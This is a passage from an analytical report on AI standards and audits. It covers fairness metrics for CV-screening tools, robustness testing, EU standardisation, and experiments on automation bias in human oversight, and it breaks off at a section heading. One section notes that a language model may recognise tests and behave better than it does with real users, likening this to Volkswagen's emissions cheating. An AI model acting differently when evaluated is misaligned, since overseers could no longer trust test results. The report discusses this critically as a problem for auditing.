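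Because principles are vague, a standard needs more than principles, but the history of medicine shows why it should still include them. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, covered only professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients. Medical ethics in that tradition did not prevent abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. As Mittelstadt recounts, medicine then needed explicit principles to identify practices as unacceptable. A principle too vague to direct a developer's daily work can therefore still give critics a reason to reject a bad rule. Morley and colleagues also regard shared principles as a necessary foundation, because people can evaluate results against them.

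### Breaking a duty into tasks, documents and tests

The case for checks is more specific in Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. They argue that a legal requirement remains a general principle until a standard breaks it down into tasks, artefacts (documents and records) and checks. They give examples for several values:

- **Robustness:** test suites, models of possible faults, and documented acceptance criteria.
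- **Transparency:** notices for users, a short public summary of the system, and logs with specified fields.
- **Human oversight:** a screen on which the operator can inspect the main variables behind a decision, override the output and record the decision.

They also argue that a shared method makes results comparable. Without one, each supplier would have to invent its own proof, and each assessor would have to judge that proof on its own terms. If ten suppliers of CV tools test robustness in ten different ways, an employer cannot tell which tool is the most robust, even if all ten are honest.

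Test methods for AI are hard to write because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, so a test that demands identical results would fail tools that work well. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation. For example, the supplier of a CV-screening tool might score the same 500 CVs in twenty runs, first with fixed settings and then under conditions closer to normal use, and report how much the selection rate varies. An independent laboratory that repeated the procedure should find a similar range, though not the same scores.

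Supporters of turning values into checks concede that methods for evaluating AI are immature, and that bias depends on context and has to be tested in realistic scenarios rather than with one score. They argue that checks let people compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold suppliers to their promises, though they do not expect checks to solve AI safety.

That case is modest and fairly convincing, but it relies on someone reading the results with the value in mind. A recruiter could click through three hundred rejections in a morning, with little real oversight, on a screen that has all the recommended functions, and the records would still be complete.

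Checks can also be too rigid. Morley and colleagues compare a speed camera, which leaves a driver free to speed in an emergency and pay the fine, with a speed bump, which slows down ambulances too. A CV tool that blocks all invitations until a recruiter has reviewed every rejection works like a speed bump. It protects applicants in most weeks, but it would also delay a hospital's urgent search for nurses. If the standard states what the review is for, the hospital can argue for an exception, such as inviting the obvious candidates now and reviewing the rejections before they go out. An auditor applying a standard that contains only the control would have to record that exception as a nonconformity.

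### When a measure misses the value

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) applies construct validity, an idea from the social sciences, to this problem. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as health, teaching quality or fairness, so researchers infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting measure captures the construct. One of the paper's examples is an American healthcare program that used the cost of past care to estimate medical need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed, and would have done so even with perfectly accurate cost data.

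Jacobs and Wallach break validity down into several questions. Three of them are useful for an employer that measures human oversight by the share of rejections a recruiter has reviewed:

- **Content validity:** does the measure cover the whole concept? A review rate leaves out whether the recruiter had the time and authority to disagree.
- **Convergent validity:** does it agree with other measures of the same thing? If recruiters review every rejection but catch only 2 of 20 deliberately wrong scores, the review rate is misleading.
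- **Consequential validity:** what happens once people use the measure? A manager whose bonus depends on the review rate will encourage quick reviews.

They treat reliability as separate from validity, because a measure can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. The reproducible tests that Bisconti and Galisai propose would establish reliability more easily than validity.

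An auditor needs a description of a concept to ask whether a measure of it is valid. If a standard requires a certain review rate but never mentions oversight, the auditor can verify the rate but has no basis for objecting that it is the wrong measure of oversight.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an internal audit process developed largely at Google. Before the audit, the product team declares its ethical objectives and principles, and the auditors then judge its decisions against them. One hypothetical case is a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm may break up a family that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The team has to decide which error to reduce at the expense of the other, and Raji and colleagues argue that nobody can settle this without stating the values behind the decision.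 They advise auditors to interview the developers and look for what the metrics leave out.

Their other case is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. It fails mostly for people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. High average accuracy could hide this, but an auditor who started from a declared principle of non-discrimination would have a reason to look for it.

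Mökander and Floridi (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, also define an audit as an assessment of whether an organisation or system behaves consistently with relevant principles or norms. They want the audit to show which values a system already contains so that people can discuss them, rather than to codify ethics.

A weakness of this approach is that the company may declare the principles itself. The imaginary company in Raji and colleagues' paper adopts transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. The list omits human oversight, so an auditor who kept strictly to it could approve a tool that nobody can overrule. Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that ethics-based audits may reinforce existing power structures. Broad principles also leave more to the auditor's judgement, so two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same tool.

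Defenders of checks could add that concerns about validity are a reason to improve measures rather than give them up. Comparing review rates with wrong scores is itself a check, and a better one than the review rate alone. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, because a standard can both require a measure and state what it is supposed to capture. This adds a sentence or two to the standard and allows an auditor to challenge the measure.

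### One tool and several kinds of fairness

Naming a value doesn't help if people disagree about what it means. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B are qualified. In both groups, a CV-screening tool picks 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

- Group A: 40 qualified + 5 unqualified = 45 selected
- Group B: 16 qualified + 8 unqualified = 24 selected

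The tool's error rates are the same for both groups. But the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 24/45, or 0.53. New York City's bias audits report this ratio, and a long-standing American rule of thumb treats anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The groups also differ in the share of selected applicants who are qualified, which is 89% for group A (40 of 45) and 67% for group B (16 of 24).

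These gaps follow from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is qualified, *h* the share of qualified applicants the tool finds, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants it picks. The formulas are:

- selection rate = *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.1 + 0.7*p*
- share of selected applicants who are qualified = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Both results depend on *p*. If *p* differs between the groups and the tool has the same error rates for both, their selection rates will differ unless *h* equals *f*, which would make the tool no better than a lottery. A tool that never picked an unqualified applicant would close the gap in the last measure, but not in selection rates.

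The supplier can adjust the tool to improve one of the figures. The table shows the results. The second and third rows are for a tool that adds or removes people in the best possible way. Each pair of figures gives group A first.

| Aim | Selected | Impact ratio | Qualified applicants found | Unqualified applicants picked | Selected who are qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 45 / 24 | 0.53 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | 89% / 67% |
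| Impact ratio of 0.8, by selecting more from B | 45 / 36 | 0.80 | 80% / 100% | 10% / 20% | 89% / 56% |
| Impact ratio of 0.8, by selecting fewer from A | 30 / 24 | 0.80 | 60% / 80% | 0% / 10% | 100% / 67% |
| Selection means the same in both groups | 45 / 18 | 0.40 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 2.5% | 89% / 89% |

To raise the impact ratio to 0.8 without rejecting anyone else from group A, the tool has to select 12 more people from group B. Only four qualified people remain in group B, so at least eight of the 12 will be unqualified. If the tool instead rejects 15 more people from group A, at least ten of them will be qualified. In the last row, selected people from both groups are equally likely to be qualified, but the impact ratio falls to 0.40, and an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B.

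Each aim is defensible. Equal error rates appeal to people who think every qualified applicant deserves the same chance. People have reason to prefer the impact ratio if they believe that the gap in qualifications results from unequal schooling and that employers should help to close it. The last aim suits an employer that wants a recommendation to mean the same thing for everyone. An engineer can calculate all the figures but can't use them to rank these aims. Mökander and Floridi call the choice between incompatible definitions of fairness "a fundamentally political question". Setting a pass mark for either the impact ratio or error rates means making that choice.

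The example also depends on knowing who is qualified. Suppose the supplier relied on managers' past ratings, and the managers had underrated ten people in group B, so that 30 people in that group were qualified instead of 20. If the tool selects one of those ten, the same rate as for others rated unqualified, it selects 17 of the 30, or 57%. The supplier's test would still show 80%, because it uses the same ratings. The impact ratio doesn't use the ratings, so it remains correct at 0.53. Even people who don't accept it as a definition of fairness therefore have a practical reason to report it.

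### Robustness of what, and to what

Robustness involves similar choices to fairness, although it sounds more technical. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness without giving metrics or thresholds. The paper argues that robustness can't be tested until someone specifies which aspect of performance must remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

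Two published studies tested neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate manipulation, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States to see whether it would work for a different population. Both teams used the same measure to compare diagnostic performance before and after the manipulation or change of population. Even so, passing one test would be weak evidence that a model could pass the other, since a model that resists manipulation may still fail on patients from another country.

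It also matters which aspect of performance a standard measures. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of a video filter for children, which should let nothing harmful through even if it blocks some acceptable videos. A shop that uses AI to detect shoplifters may accept false alarms to miss fewer thefts. A standard that required both systems to keep their overall accuracy stable would not protect either purpose very well.

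Suppose a CV-screening tool makes the right decision 90% of the time when all applicants upload digital files. If 100 of 1,000 applicants send scanned copies instead, and accuracy drops to 60% for them alone, overall accuracy is still 87%. The tool would therefore pass a test that allows a fall of five points. But all the additional errors affect the people who sent scans, who may include many without a computer at home. Whether the tool counts as robust depends on whether the standard measures average accuracy or accuracy for the worst-served group.

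Protection against manipulation can also reduce accuracy. Some applicants hide keywords in white text to raise their score, and an employer will want a tool that ignores hidden text. But Tamponi and colleagues note a trade-off between accuracy on ordinary data and resistance to attack, so a tool with this protection could make more mistakes when scoring honest applicants.

The proposed solution is a layered system. General standards would set the terms and principles, and standards for each field would list the likely disturbances and point to suitable tests. Standards bodies would also maintain a repository to which providers could propose new methods. This would help standards keep up with the technology, although providers have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass.

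### Who may settle these choices

If the choice of a metric is political, whoever makes it needs some authority to do so. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this problem in 2021 in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights.

Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the objection in detail. She is a law professor and a volunteer expert on the French standardisation commission for AI. She writes that large international companies dominate the drafting, that no parliament debates the text, and that readers usually have to pay for it because the Official Journal publishes only the reference. This can hurt a rejected applicant who wants to sue, because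 the applicant's lawyer may not think to consult the standard, which would help show what the supplier should have done.

The EU's Court of Justice has partly accepted such concerns. In *James Elliott Construction* in 2016, it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024, in a case about toy safety standards, it found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. But these rulings concern finished standards, and the value choices happen earlier, in meetings and drafts.

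Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns for transparency, complained about this earlier stage in July 2025. It objected that the Commission had not made CEN and CENELEC disclose who sits on their AI committee, JTC 21, and whose interests its members represent. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, the group also argued that the minutes were not public and that big technology companies prevailed. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The group had also requested documents in May. In late August, after the complaint, the responsible department replied that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

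In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission described its supervision of the process:

- Seven officials follow the committee's work as observers.
- CEN and CENELEC report every six months, including on how small companies and civil society take part.
- About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025.
- The Commission assesses each finished standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards.

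The Commission added that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the drafters followed the procedure and the text meets the law's essential requirements. The fairness example shows why this limit is a problem. The AI Act requires providers to deal with bias, but it does not specify whether to equalize error rates or selection rates. A standard could require either and still comply with the Act, so the choice would probably count as technical content.

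The case record for the European Commission's reply shows that the Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more open. Openness would let outsiders see who argued for which metric, though it would not by itself give them a vote.

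Ho-Dac accepts many of the criticisms but does not conclude that standards should avoid fundamental rights. In her view, standards can give suppliers methods for anticipating how a system affects people, while the binding rules stay in the law. Standards then don't have to balance rights against each other. She also argues that rights cases are complex and depend on their facts, but companies need to know in advance what to do, and standards can help them. Her argument about balancing works well for a requirement to investigate effects on older applicants, but less well for a numerical limit, which does balance one group's interests against another's.

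Bisconti and Galisai would keep such limits out of horizontal standards, which cover AI in every sector. Those standards would specify methods, processes and forms of evidence. Separate profiles would set thresholds for particular uses, so the committee writing the horizontal standards would not have to decide how many missed tumours are acceptable. A profile for clinical decisions could require a minimum rate of detected cases, and a profile for railways could use the same family of tests with different limits.

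This division of labour answers part of the objection, but a method is not neutral either. A general standard that specifies only tests of error rates will leave gaps in selection rates unmeasured in every sector. The arrangement also depends on someone writing the profiles. Medicine and transport have safety rules and specialist authorities to build on, while recruitment has discrimination law but few agreed numerical limits for software. Tamponi and colleagues found little evidence of sector-specific work on robustness, and they report that the Joint Research Centre wants sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Without a profile, the supplier's own staff set the limit, instead of a committee that outsiders can at least criticise. The European draft leaves the bias profile to the supplier in the same way.

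### Eliciting values, tracing them and disclosing the results

Several proposals try to combine explicit values with checks. Value elicitation means asking the people a system affects what matters to them. IEEE 7000 is one version, and value-sensitive design is an older research tradition with the same aim. Raji and colleagues recommend including independent experts and marginalised groups in ethical reviews, because developers often cannot see their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after a preliminary assessment, whether they might later regret the decision.

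Elicitation addresses who decides more directly than a technical committee does, and an auditor can check whether the consultation took place. But Mittelstadt is sceptical about its use in business. Researchers have tried such methods mostly in academic settings, and consulting people costs money that a company under commercial pressure may prefer to save. The methods also bring values into the discussion without guaranteeing that the finished product reflects them. If ten suppliers consult ten groups of applicants and arrive at ten different rankings, an employer will also struggle to compare their tools.

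Another approach is to record how a value became a check. In *From Principles to Practice* (2020), the AI Ethics Impact Group, led by VDE and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, proposed a model with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The entries below are invented examples for a CV tool.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Value | Human oversight |
| Criterion | Recruiters notice and correct the tool's mistakes |
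| Indicator | How many deliberately wrong scores do recruiters correct? |
| Observable | At least 18 of 20; 12 to 17; fewer than 12; no test |

This model lets critics see where to object. One critic might accept the criterion but argue that recruiters behave differently when they expect a test, while another might accept the indicator but consider 18 of 20 too low. Mittelstadt insists that each step from a principle to a practical requirement needs its own justification, since agreement on the principle does not carry over to the steps below it. A four-level table gives drafters a place to record those justifications, but it does not ensure that they are good.

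The group also proposed a label like the energy labels on appliances, with a separate rating for each value. Separate ratings prevent good privacy from hiding poor fairness, but the same problem can recur within a single value. A hiring tool with excellent oversight documents, but whose recruiters rarely catch wrong scores, might get the same middling grade as a tool that is mediocre at both. Whoever sets the weights decides how much good documents can make up for poor checking by recruiters.

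Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024) start from the legitimacy problem and see three options for the European standards bodies. The bodies could answer the hard ethical questions themselves, which would exceed their democratic mandate. They could follow whatever consensus already exists, as standards bodies have tended to do, but this can create a false sense of safety and leave the unresolved questions to developers. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt recommend the third option, "ethical disclosure by default", under which standards would require minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people closer to the case have the information they need to make the ethical decisions.

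The fairness example suits this proposal because a supplier that has the test data can report all the figures with little extra work, even though it cannot make them all equal. An employer could see that one tool has equal error rates and an impact ratio of 0.53, while another reaches 0.80 by selecting more unqualified people from group B. Unlike the confidential bias profile in the European draft, publishing several metrics would make it harder for suppliers to choose a flattering one.

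Disclosure still requires drafters to decide what to disclose, including which groups to compare and who counts as qualified. These decisions are less drastic than setting a pass mark, because publishing an extra figure does not exclude any tool from the market. For serious and well-understood harms, a minimum threshold makes more sense, since a hospital should not have to choose between diagnostic tools by reading how many tumours each one misses. In recruitment, where people disagree about the goal itself, the stronger case is for publishing several measures, provided that the reports reach someone who can act on them. A rejected applicant cannot make an employer change its software, but a trade union or an equality body could use the figures to challenge the employer's choice.

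## Experiments on whether required measures deliver the value

An auditor can quickly confirm that a CV-screening tool has an override button and shows reasons beside each score, but it takes an experiment to find out whether recruiters then catch the tool's mistakes. In the experiments so far, people with full authority to overrule an AI system still accepted many of its errors. Warnings about a specific case and evidence that is easy to check seem to help. General warnings do little, and explanations can make errors harder to catch. The evidence on robustness tests and ethics codes is more limited.

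### Professionals with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the CV-screening example comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC). In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants. Participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

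Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on the performance of an applicant they had chosen.

The professionals favoured women when they worked alone. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Their own preferences also influenced their choices, to the same extent in all three groups.

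The professionals did not follow the AI's advice closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. But the AI's weak influence still reversed the direction of gender discrimination. An auditor who treats frequent overrides as proof of oversight could be misled, because these professionals often went against the AI and still passed on its bias.

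The researchers had also warned professionals using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The professionals followed this AI as readily as the fair one. No group received the biased advice without these disclosures, so their effect is unknown, but they were not enough to prevent discrimination.

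Money may be part of the reason. In the researchers' own checks, the generic hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair model 85%, and most professionals would have earned more by always following either one. Employers who reward recruiters only for results create a similar incentive. The task was also artificial, because adding up numbers does not represent most jobs well.

In its longer report on the experiment, the JRC (2025) recommends testing both the AI and the decisions people make with its support. The draft European standard on bias makes tests of real-world outcomes optional.

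A University of Washington team also studied hiring, using simulated advice to control the amount of bias. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without recommendations and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased ones. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so the researchers could attribute a consistent preference for one race to bias.

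*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that to judge whether an AI system has biased an overseer, one has to know the correct outcome. In hiring, the paper's example, employers rarely have a clear benchmark because nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The tests for automation bias in the draft European oversight standard will therefore probably need invented job applications.

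### Automation bias and attempts to reduce it

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on crowd workers with no stake in the task. Evidence was much weaker among experts doing tasks from their own jobs, so part of the effect may come from participants who had no reason to check the AI's output.

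In a 2025 trial, faulty AI advice worsened the diagnostic reasoning of trained physicians, which makes it harder to attribute poor oversight to careless volunteers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

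The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. Some of that loss reflects the comparison group's benefit from correct advice rather than harm from bad advice, and the trial had no group working without AI to separate the two. All the physicians were trained, so the trial cannot show whether training helped, only that it did not eliminate the loss.

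*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. Training may explain this difference, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. Cadets were more resistant to bad advice but not correspondingly more likely to accept good advice. The experiment also does not cover cases where people miss a problem because the system raises no alarm.

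Practice may not help much either. In an experiment described by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers add that oversight sometimes succeeds, citing British child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

Warnings tied to individual cases have done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points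 higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The interval includes very small effects, and Qazi and colleagues did not test the two cues separately. The traffic light's reliability also depends on the models behind it. If all three models undervalued older applicants' experience, a similar light on a CV tool would show green for the errors that matter most.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) ties effective oversight to whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. An override button addresses only the third condition, and how well it does so depends on its design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.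 Requiring recruiters to justify every override, but letting them accept a score with one click, could therefore reduce the number of errors they correct, even though the records would satisfy an auditor.

Oversight may also fail to improve accuracy if the AI is better than its overseer. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which clinicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not reliably outperform the AI alone. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. Oversight in recruitment has other purposes, such as protecting applicants' rights, but a standard that justifies human review only by accuracy may lose that justification as tools improve.

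### Explanations, sources and warnings

Older studies gave little evidence that explanations help people notice errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. People were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *AI Consilium* cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

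*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a newer experiment that tested explanations and sources separately. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States answered difficult factual questions after seeing a language model's answer, which the researchers had prepared to be right or wrong. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both an explanation and links. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported averages, on the assumption that people behave the same way however often the AI is wrong.

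| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised agreement with the AI's right answers by 11 points and with its wrong answers by about 5, so they improved overall accuracy but made errors harder to catch. Sources without an explanation worked best for an overseer whose job is to catch errors. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy is higher with an explanation, so a test that measured only overall accuracy would favour a design that weakens oversight.

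Participants rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as those of right ones, at 5.5 out of 7. When explanations of wrong answers visibly contradicted themselves, agreement fell to 70%, compared with 83% for consistent ones. For example, one explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Such contradictions arose by chance in three of the twelve explanations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

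Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence, two documents per claim, on the same screen. For each of eight factual claims, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. This time 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They used wrong verdicts 39% of the time when shown an explanation of the verdict, 32% when shown an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 36% when shown neither. These differences were not statistically significant.

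All the groups had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped. Choosing more research also had no downside for participants, whereas it would take up the time of a recruiter with three hundred files. Still, 83% of the group without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups with explanations. A CV tool that summarises why an applicant scored badly could similarly discourage recruiters from reading the CV.

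Sources can also mislead users. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

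Physicians were most vulnerable when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. When they had started with the right answer and judged that no citation supported the AI's wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they judged that at least one citation did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These counts are small. Because the physicians themselves judged the citations, a persuasive wrong answer may have both changed their minds and made the citations look supportive.

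General warnings have the weakest record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. But in a study of three kinds of task, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. If a hiring tool often underrates people who change careers, saying so in the manual should therefore help recruiters more than a general disclaimer, although either could satisfy a loosely worded duty to inform users.

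These experiments all concern people who receive AI advice, so they don't show whether telling applicants that software scored them helps anyone contest a rejection.

### Robustness depends on the test

Chanda and colleagues' AI system retrieves medical literature before a language model answers. Their tests of it illustrate how much a result depends on the model and questions a tester chooses. On multiple-choice questions from existing collections, retrieval raised GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 points and that of Gemma 3, a weaker model, by 8.6 points. On open questions about cases published after the models' training, the gains were 3.4 and 22.7 points, respectively.

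Accuracy was also lower on the new cases. With retrieval, GPT-5 scored 93.0% on the existing questions and 80.5% on the new cases, while Gemma 3 fell from 85.5% to 60.2%. The change from multiple choice to free text probably explains part of the drop, so these figures do not measure robustness to new cases alone. Both comparisons covered only questions for which the system classified the evidence it had found as sufficient, less than half of each set. A supplier could truthfully report any of these figures, and an auditor would need to know which questions the supplier had left out.

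Another kind of disturbance comes from a system's users. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes tests of language models on 61 clinical cases. The models worked on each case 20 times under each of three conditions: alone, with clinical context added by an expert, and with misleading context. As the title indicates, clinicians' input can steer a model toward either accurate or harmful recommendations. A test that only blurred images or added spelling mistakes would miss this weakness. In recruitment, a comparable test would add a recruiter's note such as "seems overqualified" and check whether the candidate's score changed.

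All such tests assume that a system behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. This assumption was false in Volkswagen's diesel scandal. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts that software in certain cars kept emissions within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may pick up cues that a scenario is artificial and behave better than it would with real users without anyone having planned it.

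A model may recognise a test every time it is run, so repeating the test does not establish how the model behaves outside it. Testers can disguise the test or compare its results with records from actual use. But if the model behaves equally well in an obvious test and a disguised one, it may have recognised both. Tests of human oversight have a similar weakness if the recruiters being tested expect them.

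### An ethics code for software developers

McNamara and colleagues tested whether naming values changes decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and to choose what they would do in 11 situations. A randomly selected group learned that the company's culture rested on the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of the code. The control group learned only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any situation, among either students or professionals.

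This is weaker evidence against naming values than it seems. The control group also received an explicit commitment to ethics, so the experiment compares a detailed code with a general statement. In some situations, the code could make little difference because most people would have acted ethically without it. Only 7 of the 90 people without the code would have copied confidential data to a personal drive to work at home, compared with 5 of the 78 with it.

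The samples were also small. In a situation about collecting user data, 15 of 49 professionals with the code chose the first of two options, compared with 22 of 56 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −27 to +9 percentage points, which includes effects that would matter in practice. The participants reported what they would do, and nobody checked whether they had applied the code. Auditors do check, and in the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites, codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them.

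A memorable example may influence decisions more than a code of ethics. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which 19 students mentioned afterwards. None of those 19 would have built software to cheat a test, but some of the other students would have (p = 0.013). The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so students who follow such news may already be more cautious.

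### The missing comparison of standards

None of these experiments compares audits under a standard that names values with audits under one that turns them into checks. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind, nor a later study that sets principles, checklists and concrete requirements against each other on the same task. A first experiment could use auditors and prepared case files:

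1. An independent panel prepares files on fictitious CV tools, with logs, manuals and test results. Some files contain a serious defect, such as a recruiter who approves rejections without opening the CVs, and others contain none.
2. A separate team, which has not seen the files, writes three versions of a standard of similar length. One states and defines the values, one contains only controls and thresholds, and one combines the two.
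3. The researchers assign auditors at random to a version and give them all the same files, training and time.
4. They record how many defects each auditor finds, how many sound tools each auditor wrongly criticises, and how far auditors with the same version agree.

The researchers should keep the two teams apart because the choice of defects could decide the result. Controls will probably do well on defects their drafters foresaw, and named values may do better on the others. The researchers should therefore report results for foreseen and unforeseen defects separately.

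The experiment would be affordable. Suppose auditors find 30% of unforeseen defects when the standard lists only controls and 50% when it also names the values. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 90 judgements in each group (7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2²). If each auditor judges eight such defects and the correlation between one auditor's judgements is 0.2, each group needs 216 judgements (90 × (1 + 7 × 0.2)), or 27 auditors.

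A second experiment would test whether the standard helps applicants, not just whether it exposes defects on paper. Researchers would randomly assign employers to a version of the standard several months before an audit, giving them time to change their tools and procedures. They would then send each employer matched fictitious applications, including some from strong candidates whom the tool tends to underrate, and count how many of those candidates a recruiter advances despite the tool's low rating. They would need the employers' consent in advance, without revealing when the applications would arrive.

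## Checklists and audits in use

Evidence on how AI checklists and audits work in practice comes from people who have filled in checklists, carried out audits or watched a law take effect. Teams that applied ALTAI to their own systems found gaps, but often left the harder questions to someone else. Auditors say they focus on bias, privacy and explainability. New York City reduced fairness in hiring to a ratio that employers must publish. Researchers found audits on the websites of only 18 of the 391 employers they checked.

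### ALTAI and an emergency brake

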